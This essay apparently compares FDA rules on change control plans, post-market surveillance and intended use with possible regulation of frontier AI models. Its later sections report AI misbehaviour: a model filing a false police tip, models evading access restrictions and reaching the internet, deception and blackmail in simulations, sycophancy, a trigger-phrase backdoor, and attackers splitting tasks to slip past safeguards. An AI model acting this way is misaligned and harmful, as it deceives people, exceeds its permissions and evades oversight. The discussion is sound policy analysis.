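In the patient monitor example, the stated margin compares a new version only with the original. This comparison has the weakness that Feng and colleagues found in their simulations. If retraining raised the sensitivity to 96%, a later version could fall to 89% and still pass. Elsewhere in the guidance, the FDA addresses this by recommending that makers compare a new version with both the original and the latest one.

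Section 515C applies the same principle to competitors. A company seeking a 510(k) for a similar device must compare it with the version the FDA authorized, not one later changed under a plan, unless the FDA has cleared the changed version in a later submission. Otherwise, a decline in performance allowed under one company's plan could become part of the baseline for the next company's device.

In the FDA's second scenario, the maker retrains the software and finds that its sensitivity and false alarm rate are unchanged, but that it can now predict instability before it begins. To add this claim to the label, the maker needs a new submission, because the plan contained no methods for testing predictions of a future state.

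This is sensible even if the prediction is accurate. An alarm about a patient who is already unstable calls for immediate treatment, and a doctor can quickly see whether it was right. A prediction might lead the doctor to treat someone who looks well, and if the patient then stays well, nobody can easily tell whether the treatment worked or the prediction was wrong. A trial of the prediction would need to measure different outcomes from a trial of the original alarm.

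### How many devices have a plan

*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) examines the public summaries of all 168 machine learning-enabled devices that the FDA authorized in 2024. Only 28 (17%) had a change control plan. Of those 28, fifteen were in radiology, four in neurology and three in anesthesiology. US companies made 17 of the 28.

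Carvalho and colleagues give a much lower figure of 15 AI devices with plans up to the end of 2024, among 53 devices of all kinds. If the two counts use the same definition, they cannot both be right, because Almarie and colleagues' total for one year exceeds Carvalho and colleagues' total for all years. Almarie and colleagues checked each device's summary by hand, so their count for that year is probably better.

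Almarie and colleagues suggest that manufacturers were still unsure how to use the plans. Timing may also partly explain the low number, because the final guidance appeared in December, after the FDA had authorized most of that year's devices. A plan should appeal to a company that updates its software often. The median time from submission to clearance was 151 days for a 510(k), so a company submitting three updates one after another would wait about 15 months. But a company that expects one modest update in several years may find a plan more work than a single new submission.

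### The Fibresolve update

Fibresolve is a program that helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. It analyzes a chest scan and may spare some patients a surgical biopsy. The FDA authorized it through the De Novo route in 2024, with a change control plan. The first version used only the scan. The second adds another AI model that also considers the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, a measure of how much air the patient can breathe out. If any of these are missing, the program uses the first version.

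*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) tested the update on the 300 patients from the first version's main study, 83 of whom had IPF. The team, which includes employees of the maker, IMVARIA, had trained both versions on other patients. Under the plan, the new version had to meet the original targets of more than 30% sensitivity and more than 80% specificity, and be non-inferior to the first version within a margin of 10 percentage points.

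| | First version | Second version | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 41.0% (34 of 83) | 44.6% (37 of 83) | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity | 86.6% (188 of 217) | 88.0% (191 of 217) | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

The update passed because both intervals stay well above a loss of 10 points. Both also include zero, so the test did not show that the second version is better. The two versions gave the same answer for 290 of the 300 patients. For 29 of these patients, the program had fallen back on the first version, so the test compared that version with itself.

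The 10-point margin is wide for a program with a sensitivity of 41%. In principle, an update could miss nearly a quarter of the patients that the first version detects and still meet the margin. IMVARIA based the margin on the lower end of the confidence interval for the first version's sensitivity, 31%. A smaller original study would have produced a wider interval, so the same method would have allowed a larger drop in sensitivity. A margin based on how many missed diagnoses doctors would accept would not depend on the size of the original study.

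Testing both versions on the same patients made the comparison more precise, because differences between patients could not affect it. But the cases date from 2005 to 2018, so they are weaker evidence about current scanners and treatments. In its checklist, the FDA asks how a maker will keep its data relevant as both change. IMVARIA would also learn more about these 300 patients each time it tested another version on them.

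Even so, Fibresolve is a good example of what the plans are for. The FDA had agreed in advance to the type of change, the targets and the margin, and adding a few patient details to a scan does not change the program's purpose. Doctors can also see that the update did not improve detection among patients whose lungs still worked fairly well, since both versions detected only 11.8% of IPF cases in that group.

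### Objections to the plans

One objection is that the FDA never sees the test results before an update reaches patients. The agency answers that the maker must produce the same evidence it would otherwise have submitted and keep it on file under its quality system, the procedures that device makers must follow in design and production. Inspectors can then read it. But the FDA says it does not intend to review these changes again when the maker next submits the device, so inspections matter a great deal. By August 2025, the agency had lost more than 400 workers who support inspections, and its device center had lost over a fifth of its staff, according to ProPublica figures cited by The FDA Group.

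Public summaries often lack the figures outsiders need to check an update. Almarie and colleagues found that only 49 of the 168 public summaries from 2024 gave both sensitivity and specificity. A doctor who does not know how well the original device worked cannot judge whether an update performs within, say, 3 points of it. The FDA recommends that public summaries describe the planned changes, the tests and the required performance, but makers can leave out trade secrets.

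Another complaint is that the FDA's quality rules can miss devices that get worse when nobody has changed them. Under those rules, makers verify a device again when they change its design. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, points out that generative AI may change continuously or drift without any distinct modification to prompt such a check. She thinks change control plans could help. For example, a plan can name a drop in performance as a reason to retrain, though someone still has to measure performance to notice the drop.

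The plans also favor changes that are easy to foresee. The FDA could make the plans more useful by accepting broader descriptions, such as "any retraining that improves accuracy," but it would then know less about what it was authorizing. As a partial compromise, more comprehensive testing can support a broader set of changes. A maker with a large, varied and regularly renewed test set could reasonably get more freedom than one with 300 old scans.

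### The EU rule on changes planned in advance

Article 43(4) of the EU's AI Act is similar. High-risk AI systems, which include many AI medical devices, must pass a conformity assessment before sale and another after any "substantial modification." When a system keeps learning after it goes on sale, a change does not count as substantial if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the technical documentation for the first assessment. The documentation must also explain how the system will still comply with the law after these changes.

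This covers roughly the first two parts of an American plan, in much less detail. The AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not plan in the initial assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. But Carvalho and colleagues object that the Act has no clear definition of the term and no specific guidance on protocols for changing an algorithm. The definition does not settle how precisely a provider must describe a change for it to count as planned. "We will retrain the model each month" might be enough for one assessor and too vague for another. Article 96 requires the European Commission to write guidelines on the question.

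Article 43(4) is also narrower in that its exemption refers to systems that continue to learn after sale. American plans explicitly cover both automatic learning and updates that people develop and install, like the one to Fibresolve.

The AI Act as adopted in 2024 applies its high-risk rules to medical devices from August 2, 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing this to August 2028 at the latest. Under either date, device makers could not yet rely on Article 43(4) in December 2026 and still had to follow the EU's separate rules on device changes.

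### Devices built on someone else's model

A device maker can plan only the changes it controls. Many new medical products send queries to a general-purpose model owned by another company, which may update the model at any time.

In August 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that sets no policy. According to Covington, the agency would evaluate the finished device, not the general-purpose model inside it. It asked how device makers could detect and respond to a supplier's updates to that model, for instance through contracts or technical controls. It also suggested that model developers could voluntarily file confidential information with the FDA, which device makers could then cite with permission.

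Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) explains that a device might be retested after a change on the same benchmarks used before its authorization, possibly under a change control plan. Innolitics, a consultancy that sells help with FDA submissions, advises device makers to negotiate a fixed version of the model and advance notice of changes. In 2024, the company asked the FDA whether repeating a performance test every night would be enough to detect an unannounced update.

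A nightly test could catch a large change within a day, but a small one is harder to detect. If a device answers 90% of 500 test questions correctly, chance alone can move the score by about 2.6 points in either direction when the questions are new each night. Using the same questions every night removes most of this variation but could miss a change that affects other questions. A fixed version avoids the problem while the supplier keeps running it. When the supplier retires that version, the device maker has to switch, even if its plan doesn't describe the new one.

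Hospitals may also want to change a model themselves. Mosaic Clinical Technologies has filed a citizen petition with the FDA about models that interpret both images and text and that sellers expect hospitals to fine-tune on their own data. According to The FDA Group, Mosaic asks whether such a model is itself a device that needs authorization, and whether it is a component or a finished product. If the FDA treats it as a component, the seller might not need a change control plan, and the hospital might become responsible for tests it has never had to run.

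### A change control plan for a frontier model

No regulator authorizes frontier models this way, but a change control plan for one is fairly easy to sketch. Suppose a regulator has authorized a chatbot whose filter lets through 2% of forbidden requests and wrongly blocks 8% of harmless ones. The plan might include one change the developer can make after its own tests, one that also depends on other people's findings, and one that always needs a new submission.

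| Change | Condition | If the condition is not met |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted: retrain the filter so that it blocks fewer harmless requests | Wrongful blocks fall significantly, and the share of forbidden requests let through is within 0.5 points of the original 2% | The developer keeps the old filter |
| Conditional: train the model further on programming | An outside evaluator confirms that hacking ability stays below a fixed threshold and that deception has not increased beyond a set margin over the original model | The developer stops the release and makes a new submission |
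| Excluded: publish the weights | None, since the plan cannot cover it | The developer always makes a new submission |

The first change closely resembles retraining the patient monitor. If the filter's true performance on forbidden requests stayed the same, the developer would have to test each version on about 12,300 of them to have an 80% chance of passing. Automated tests could handle that many, though the requests would have to include new methods of attack. The developer could also restore the old filter quickly if the new one failed in use.

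Unexpected abilities cause trouble in the second row. Training on programming may also make the model better at persuasion, at recognizing tests or at something nobody has thought to measure. The patient monitor's maker could keep its discovery off the label until the FDA had reviewed it. That software can only sound an alarm, so doctors would have little reason to use it as a predictor unless they were told it was one. A chatbot can respond to almost any request, so users can find and exploit a new ability within hours of release, even if the developer never advertised it or doesn't know it exists.

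A change control plan could require the developer to run a broad set of tests and submit the software to the FDA again after any surprising result. But a harmless update would often fail one of the tests by chance, and stricter alarm thresholds would miss more real changes. The tests also could not detect an ability they did not cover. A plan based on OpenAI's standard evaluations would have allowed the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

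Revising the plan after each surprise could take too long. An FDA decision on a 510(k) takes a median of 151 days. If a regulator took that long to rule on a revised plan, a developer releasing major updates as often as GPT-4o received them, about every ten weeks, would have two more ready before the ruling. It would have to delay them or release them under a plan it already knew was inadequate.

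A change control plan binds only the developer that holds it, so it doesn't bind others who fine-tune the model. When customers fine-tune a model on the developer's computers, the regulator could require each new version to pass the plan's tests before the developer serves it. This would catch many accidental failures, but probably not a model like the one Betley and colleagues trained to misbehave only when a certain phrase appeared.

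A change control plan depends on testing each change when it happens, but once a model's weights are public, nobody has to run the plan's tests. The regulator could require the developer to fine-tune the model for harmful purposes before publication, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, but it would then be judging all later changes in a single decision.

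## Surveillance after approval

Neither a trial of ordinary size nor the tests in a change control plan can rule out a rare harm. Suppose 3,000 people take a new drug in its trials and none develops liver failure. If the true risk is *p*, the chance of seeing no cases is (1 − *p*)<sup>3,000</sup>. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 1 in 1,000, so that value is the 95% upper limit on the risk. The limit is close to 3 divided by the number of people, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. If 10 million people later take the drug, up to 10,000 cases of liver failure would be compatible with the trial result.

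To exclude a risk of 1 in 100,000, the company would need to observe no cases among about 300,000 people, 100 times as many as in a large Phase III trial.

The rule of three works for conditions that almost nobody gets without the drug. For more common conditions, researchers have to compare people who take the drug with people who don't. If 1% of patients have a heart attack each year without the drug, and the drug raises this to 1.5%, researchers need to follow about 7,700 people in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

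Regulators therefore rely on post-market surveillance, the collection and analysis of evidence about a product's harms and performance once it is on sale.

### Reports from doctors, patients and makers

The oldest method is to wait for people to report problems. The FDA has long collected these reports in two databases, FAERS for drugs and MAUDE for devices. Doctors and patients can report problems, but companies have to. A drug maker has 15 days to report a reaction that is serious and unexpected. A device maker usually has 30 days to report a death, a serious injury, or a malfunction that could cause either if it happened again.

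To find a signal among millions of drug reports, analysts check whether a reaction makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one drug. The figures below are invented.

| | Liver failure | Other reactions | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | 40 | 1,960 | 2,000 |
| All other drugs | 4,000 | 996,000 | 1,000,000 |

Liver failure accounts for 2% of the reports about the new drug and 0.4% of the reports about other drugs, so the disproportionality ratio is 5. A common screening rule requires at least three cases, a ratio of at least 2 and a difference too large to attribute to chance. This drug meets all three conditions, which is a good reason to investigate it.

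The ratio does not measure risk, because the table does not give the number of people who took the drug. Forty cases would be 1 in 500 if 20,000 people took it and 1 in 500,000 if 20 million did, but the ratio would be 5 either way. The ratio can also fall for reasons unrelated to liver failure. If 2,000 more people reported that the drug made them nauseous, the ratio for liver failure would drop to 2.5.

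Sales figures can supply a rough denominator for the rate of adverse reactions, but the count of cases is unreliable. Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies in 2006 and found that a median of 94% of adverse reactions went unreported. At that rate, 40 reports would represent about 670 cases. Reporting also rises when a drug is new or in the news, so a jump in reports may reflect publicity.

### Sentinel, required studies and restricted distribution

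Active surveillance starts with a known group of patients and counts what happens to them. In 2007, Congress told the FDA to build such a system, now called Sentinel. Insurers and health systems convert their records to a common format but keep them on their own computers. The FDA sends each of them the same program, and they return the totals.

An early test of the idea involved dabigatran, a blood thinner approved in 2010. It drew many reports of bleeding, including more than 500 deaths in 2011. The FDA used Sentinel's pilot version to compare patients starting dabigatran with those starting warfarin, the older alternative, and found that the dabigatran patients did not bleed more often. Doctors had probably been quicker to report bleeding on a new drug than on one already known to cause it. But the pilot made little adjustment for differences between the two groups of patients. A larger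 FDA study in 2015 that did adjust for them found about 28% more stomach and bowel bleeding on dabigatran than on warfarin, and about two-thirds less bleeding in the brain.

Records cannot fully replace randomization, so the FDA can also require a Phase IV study. In 2011 it required makers of long-acting asthma inhalers to test whether adding these drugs to a steroid made serious attacks more likely. The four main trials enrolled about 41,000 patients and found no significant increase. The FDA removed its strongest warning from the combined inhalers in December 2017, more than six years after ordering the trials.

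The strictest option is to restrict distribution to patients who meet certain conditions. Clozapine, an antipsychotic, can destroy a patient's white blood cells. From 1990, US pharmacies could dispense it only to patients with recent blood tests, and a national registry recorded the results. Of the 99,502 patients who took it in the first five years, 382 developed the condition and 12 died of it. Earlier experience had suggested there would be 995 cases and 149 deaths. The registry both prevented harm and measured it, because it included everyone who took the drug. The program also burdened patients and pharmacies, and the FDA ended it in 2025 after deciding it was no longer necessary.

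### Rofecoxib's five years on the market

Merck sold rofecoxib, under the name Vioxx, as a painkiller that was easier on the stomach than older ones.

| Date | Event | Months since approval |
|---|---|---|
| May 1999 | The FDA approves rofecoxib | 0 |
| November 2000 | Researchers publish VIGOR, a trial against an older painkiller | 18 |
| April 2002 | The label gains information about heart risks | 35 |
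| August 2004 | An FDA scientist presents a study of insurance patients | 63 |
| September 2004 | Merck stops a placebo trial called APPROVe and withdraws the drug | 64 |

VIGOR compared a high dose of rofecoxib with naproxen in 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis. Serious stomach and bowel problems were about half as common on rofecoxib, but heart attacks were several times as common (0.4% against 0.1%). Merck attributed the difference in heart attacks to naproxen protecting the heart. The trial had no placebo group to test this, but naproxen would have had to prevent about 80% of heart attacks to explain the difference, far more than aspirin does.

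Spontaneous reports helped little either, because an older person with arthritis may well have a heart attack without taking any painkiller, so a doctor has little reason to suspect the drug. Graham and colleagues instead used the records of 1.4 million members of Kaiser Permanente, a Californian health system. They found that the odds of serious heart disease were 59% higher on rofecoxib than on celecoxib, a similar drug, and more than three times as high at large doses. Their data ended in 2001, but they did not present the results until 2004.

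The decisive evidence came from APPROVe, a trial designed to test whether rofecoxib prevented growths in the colon. It therefore compared the drug with a placebo for up to three years. Of the 1,287 patients on rofecoxib, 46 had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 26 of the 1,299 on placebo. Graham's team estimated that the drug had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

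Jüni and colleagues later pooled the randomized trials and found that by the end of 2000, with 52 heart attacks among 20,742 patients, the risk of heart attack on rofecoxib was already 2.3 times as high as in the control groups. Merck disputed their choice of trials. If Jüni and colleagues were right, the evidence existed nearly four years before the withdrawal, but nobody with the power to act had combined it. The FDA also could not order a new label at the time and had to negotiate the wording with Merck. The 2007 law gave the agency stronger powers partly because of this.

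### How well surveillance works for medical AI

The best-known failure of a medical AI program came to light because a hospital checked it. Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, offered a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals used it without FDA review. Wong and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 63% of the time. Epic had reported 76% to 83%, and guessing would give 50%. The model raised an alarm in 18% of stays and still missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases. Epic replied that hospitals were supposed to tune the model before using it.

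Epic overhauled its sepsis model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients, so the Michigan figures no longer describe the model it sells. Local training may well improve accuracy, but it also gives each hospital a different version, which makes one hospital's results weak evidence about another's. In 2024, Kamran and colleagues re-examined the older model and found that it did little better than guessing when they counted only the predictions made before doctors had recognized sepsis. Much of its apparent accuracy had come from information such as the tests doctors ordered when they already suspected sepsis.

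MAUDE would probably not have exposed these problems even if Epic had been obliged to report to it. A doctor notices a patient with sepsis, not an alarm that failed to sound. Studies of the AI devices that MAUDE does cover suggest similar gaps:

- Lyell and colleagues (2023) examined 266 reports on devices that use machine learning. Most concerned the data going into the device, such as poor images. Mistakes in how people used the devices made up only 7% of events but were about four times as likely to cause harm.
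- Handley and colleagues (2024) read 429 reports. They judged that AI might have contributed to 108 of the events, and for another 148 they could not tell because the report contained too little information.
- Babic and colleagues (2025) found fewer than 1,000 reports for more than 800 AI devices authorized from 2010 to 2023, and a handful of products accounted for nearly all of them. The silence about the other devices could mean that they work well or that nobody is reporting.

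The FDA has been looking for better ways to monitor devices than waiting for reports. *From Bench to Bedside* (Solaiman, 2025) notes that the agency's 2025 draft guidance discusses monitoring plans to detect changes in the data. In September 2025, the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in actual use, including which signs should trigger a response and who should watch for them. In 2026, it began taking applications for TEMPO, a pilot program that lets makers of certain digital health devices offer them before full authorization if they collect and share data on how patients fare.

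Measuring performance in use is difficult even with a willing maker, because the true answer may come months later or never. Solozobov describes a common workaround, which estimates a program's accuracy from its own confidence scores. The estimate is sound if, for example, the program is right 90% of the time when its confidence score is 90%. But when the relationship between the data and the disease changes, the scores become unreliable, and the method typically overestimates accuracy just when an accurate estimate is most needed.

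As with the patient monitor's predictions, successful treatment can make a correct warning look wrong. A hospital that judged a sepsis program by its patient records would therefore count some useful alarms as errors. Withholding some alarms at random would solve this, but few hospitals would be willing to.

### Reports that omit the software version

Suppose a program that looks for strokes reads a million scans. The old version reads 900,000 and leads to 90 reports of missed strokes, or 1 per 10,000 scans. A new version reads the other 100,000 and leads to 60 reports, or 6 per 10,000. If the reports include the version, the maker can see that the new one has six times the rate of reported misses and withdraw it. If they don't, the maker sees only that reports have risen from 100 to 150 per million scans, which publicity or better reporting could explain.

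The FDA's unique device identifiers help identify a device when the person reporting a problem includes them. Chatbots usually have no such number. A complaint about "GPT-4o" could concern any of that model's updates, and two users on the same day may have had different versions because of an A/B test. Users cannot be expected to know which version they had. A developer that has kept the record can look up the configuration if the report includes the account and the exact time.

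### Incident reporting duties in California and the EU

Developers of frontier models now have to report some incidents too. California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) requires them to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. In the EU, the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, and the code of practice sets the deadlines.

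| | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | Death or injury from tampering with or theft of weights, or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; deception of the developer that evades its controls and materially raises catastrophic risk | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of fundamental rights; serious cybersecurity breaches |
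| Deadline | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for most other harm |
| Is the model named? | The law does not list it among the required contents | Yes |
| Can the public read the reports? | No, only an anonymized annual summary | The code creates no public register |

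California's definition is narrow. For most purposes, a catastrophic risk means one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. Stolen weights count only if somebody is hurt, and deception does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit it. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not cover the break-in at Hugging Face, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, considers the omission a mistake. A drug regulator with similar rules would require companies to report a disaster but not the abnormal liver tests that came before it.

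The law requires the state's reporting form to include the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use. The Office of Emergency Services could also ask for the model's name and version, which developers could supply with almost no effort. Members of the public can also file reports, though most will not know whether an incident meets the definition.

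Public access is the largest difference from medicine. Anyone can search the FDA's reports on drugs and devices, so outside researchers could study AI devices in MAUDE. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law. The state's first annual summary is due on January 1, 2027, according to the Office of Emergency Services' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, and will contain only anonymized, combined information. Secrecy may encourage developers to be frank, and some reports will describe weaknesses that attackers could exploit, but nobody outside the government will be able to compare developers' records.

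These rules are still developing. Ziosi and colleagues urge California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares California's reporting duties with those in New York and Illinois. New York will give developers 72 hours to report an incident after they determine that one occurred. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered new safety rules that revive parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). In November, California set out its next steps on mandatory standards and oversight in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

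### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On the night of July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a message to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It said it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene, and asked the police to get in touch. The model had been making up example tasks on randomly chosen webpages and carrying them out. Its instructions forbade it to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but did not forbid filling in forms, according to *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), an ABC News story published by 102.5 The Bone.

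Anthropic discovered the message on September 28 and told the police on October 7. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police then found it in their records, where it had been marked as spam and never forwarded to detectives. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" unacceptable. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the case with others in which its models submitted sensitive forms, got around access restrictions or exploited basic software flaws. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal in all of these cases.

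Detection took 72 of the 81 days, and reporting took nine. Both California and the EU count their deadlines from when the developer learns of an incident, so Anthropic would have met a 15-day deadline if one had applied. None applied under SB 53, because nobody was hurt and no catastrophe was expected. To shorten this kind of delay, a law would have to require developers to review what their models do on outside websites within, say, a week.

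The police had no realistic way to detect the problem themselves, whereas a hospital at least knows which drug its patient took. The message looked like one from a person, so a detective who read it would have had no reason to blame an AI company, and it could have wasted time or cast suspicion on somebody. It went to spam instead, and officials have not explained why.

### Public incident databases

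Several organizations collect AI incidents from the news and other public sources. These databases help researchers find examples and new kinds of failure, but their totals are hard to interpret. One entry in the incident monitor of the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, covers a laboratory finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had emotion-like internal states that could lead it to deceive or blackmail in simulations. OECD's *Anthropic Finds Claude AI Can Engage in Deceptive and Harmful Behaviors* (2026) notes, in an AI-written summary, that no real-world harm occurred. The monitor covers hazards as well as incidents, so its entries can't all be counted as harms.

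Press coverage also favors famous companies and strange events. A developer that publishes its own mistakes will have more entries than one that hides them. None of these databases could have included the Philadelphia tip before October, because only Anthropic knew about it.

### What developers can learn from their logs

A developer that hosts its own model has a nearly complete record of how many people used each version, when they used it, and how it responded. Drug regulators have always lacked such a record, so they could never use FAERS to calculate what share of a drug's users had a given problem. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent.

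A count of suicidal ChatGPT users does not measure harm, because many of them would have been suicidal without ChatGPT and some may have been helped by it. OpenAI's logs usually end with the conversation, so to learn what happened to these users, it would have to compare users of different versions or link its records to health data. Rofecoxib is the closer comparison, because the danger would be a modest increase in a problem that is already common.

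Incident rates also depend on the choice of denominator. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that in September 2026 Anthropic looked for cases in which its models had reached the open internet during cybersecurity exercises. It found four in 481 million transcripts, or about 1 in 120 million. But all four came from evaluations built by one outside partner, with the usual cyber safeguards off, and most of the transcripts probably came from runs where this could not have happened. The relevant rate is the number of cases per run of that partner's exercises, which would be much higher. Anthropic considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is instructing the model to attack anything.

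The rule of three applies to logs only if the developer can recognize the harm. Suppose an automated monitor reads 300 million conversations and finds no case of some dangerous behavior. The 95% upper limit on the behavior's rate is 1 in 100 million if the monitor would detect every case, but 1 in 10 million if it would detect only one in ten. If it cannot detect the behavior at all, no number of conversations can establish a limit.

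People who deliberately misuse a model try to lower that detection rate, whereas patients rarely try to hide a bad reaction to a drug. In November 2025, Anthropic described a spying campaign against about 30 organizations, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers told Claude that they worked for a security company and split the attack into small tasks that each looked innocent. Anthropic detected the campaign, but an attacker who spread those tasks over several accounts, or several companies' models, would be harder to find.

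Privacy limits what developers can monitor, partly by their own choice. Some business customers have contracts under which the developer does not store their conversations, and the developer deletes other business customers' data after about 30 days. This protects medical and legal secrets, but it may leave the developer with nothing to examine when a slow harm appears. If developers kept everything indefinitely, however, thieves or governments could obtain the records. A reasonable compromise is to keep counts by version for years and conversations for a much shorter time.

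Other harms are never recognizable in the log. Someone defrauded by a letter written with a chatbot may not have an account, and the conversation that produced it may look like a request for help with business correspondence. Developers could give such people a way to report problems, as SB 53 does for critical incidents, but the victims would have to know that a model was involved. Developers of open-weight models have no log. They can count downloads, but one download may serve a single hobbyist or a company with a million customers.

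For hosted models, a regulator could copy Sentinel's design. It would send every developer the same question, such as how often each version of their model helped with a certain kind of attack. The developers would search their own records and return only totals, which would protect most users' privacy and allow comparisons between companies. The regulator would need to test the developers' monitors on planted examples, because otherwise the company with the weakest monitor would report the fewest harms.

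## The limits of approving a product for a stated use

A regulator that compares the harms of different models must first decide which harms to count. For a drug, that depends on its intended use, which also determines whom a trial should enroll, what it should measure and what it should compare the drug with.

### How the intended use shapes a trial

Semaglutide is the drug in Ozempic and Wegovy. Its maker, Novo Nordisk, ran separate trials for each use. The table lists one trial for each of three uses.

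| Use | Participants | What the trial measured | Semaglutide / placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 2 diabetes | 388 people with diabetes | Change in HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, after 30 weeks | About −1.5 points / almost none |
| Weight loss | 1,961 people with obesity or excess weight but no diabetes | Change in body weight after 68 weeks | −14.9% / −2.4% |
| Preventing heart attacks and strokes | 17,604 people with heart disease and excess weight but no diabetes | Heart attack, stroke or cardiovascular death over about 3 years | 6.5% / 8.0% |

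The diabetes trial could not have supported the third claim, because even if its participants had faced the same risk as those in the heart trial, only about five would have had a heart attack or stroke or died of cardiovascular causes in 30 weeks. In the weight trial, both groups also received advice on diet and exercise, because the drug had to do better than advice alone. The use also affects how much harm is acceptable. A patient may accept months of nausea to avoid a second heart attack but not to lose a few pounds.

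### Off-label prescribing and its restraints

Once a drug is on sale, US doctors can prescribe it for almost anything. Radley and colleagues (2006) estimated that 21% of the use of 160 common drugs in American doctors' offices in 2001 was off-label, and that 73% of this off-label use had little or no scientific support. That is about 15% of all use of these drugs.

Eguale and colleagues (2016) found a lower share in Quebec, where they followed 46,021 patients whose doctors recorded the reason for each prescription. About 12% of prescriptions were off-label, and 81% of those lacked strong evidence. After adjustment for other differences, patients had adverse events about 54% more often on these prescriptions than on on-label ones. Off-label prescriptions with strong evidence showed no clear increase, so the added risk seems to come from the lack of evidence rather than from off-label use itself.

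Off-label use can save lives, as when American doctors began giving dexamethasone to COVID-19 patients after the RECOVERY trial. But the heart drugs that increased deaths in the CAST trial were also off-label for most of its patients, because they were approved only for more serious rhythm disorders.

Doctors' training restrains off-label prescribing, as does the risk of losing their license or being sued by patients. Insurers often refuse to pay for a use without published support, and drug companies generally may not promote off-label uses. In 2009 Pfizer agreed to pay $2.3 billion, partly for promoting the painkiller Bextra for uses and doses that the FDA had declined to approve on safety grounds. The limits on promotion have weakened somewhat since 2012, when a federal appeals court overturned a salesman's conviction because it rested on his speech about off-label uses.

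A general-purpose model has no equivalent of the doctor, so its users decide for themselves what to use it for, often several times in one conversation. A developer can forbid some uses in its terms of service, but the model has no label listing the uses the developer has tested, so nearly every use is, in a sense, off-label.

Testing the model on a mixture of uses can miss a decline in one of them. Suppose 5% of conversations concern health, and an update raises the rate of serious errors in them from 2% to 6%. If the rate in all other conversations falls from 2% to 1.8%, the overall rate stays at about 2%, and a developer looking only at that rate would not notice that the rate for health had tripled.

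### Health advice from chatbots

Health is one of the largest unlabeled uses. In January 2026, OpenAI said more than 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health and wellness. It then launched ChatGPT Health, which can connect to a user's medical records, and said the product was not intended for diagnosis or treatment.

Under US law, software can be a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, and the FDA judges that intention largely from the maker's claims. The same model weights can therefore be used in both a regulated device and an unregulated chatbot. A company that disclaims any medical purpose may reach far more patients than one that promises a medical benefit and has to prove it. Woebot Health, which made a therapy chatbot, closed its app in June 2025, and its founder largely blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements.

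In November 2025, the FDA asked its digital health advisory committee about mental health devices that use generative AI, none of which it had yet authorized. The agency described a hypothetical chatbot that doctors would prescribe to adults with depression, then versions that would be available without a prescription, diagnose depression by themselves, treat several conditions or serve children. Each version would need a different trial. A chatbot available without a prescription, for instance, would need testing on people whom no doctor had diagnosed. Committee members thought the devices might widen access to care, but they worried about missed signs of suicide risk and wanted human oversight.

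The FDA has since moved further from regulating general chatbots. In January 2026, it loosened its guidance on wellness products and on software that supports doctors' decisions, and Commissioner Makary said that companies could offer software that only provides information without FDA regulation. Under its August discussion paper, the agency would evaluate only finished medical devices. Some states have instead regulated how AI is used. Illinois has banned AI from providing therapy since August 2025, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation.

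A trial can test a chatbot for a stated use. Heinz and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a risk of eating disorders to use Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy, or to join a waiting list. Among users with depression, symptoms fell by about half on average. Because the trial compared Therabot only with a waiting list, it could not show whether Therabot was better than a human therapist or an ordinary chatbot.

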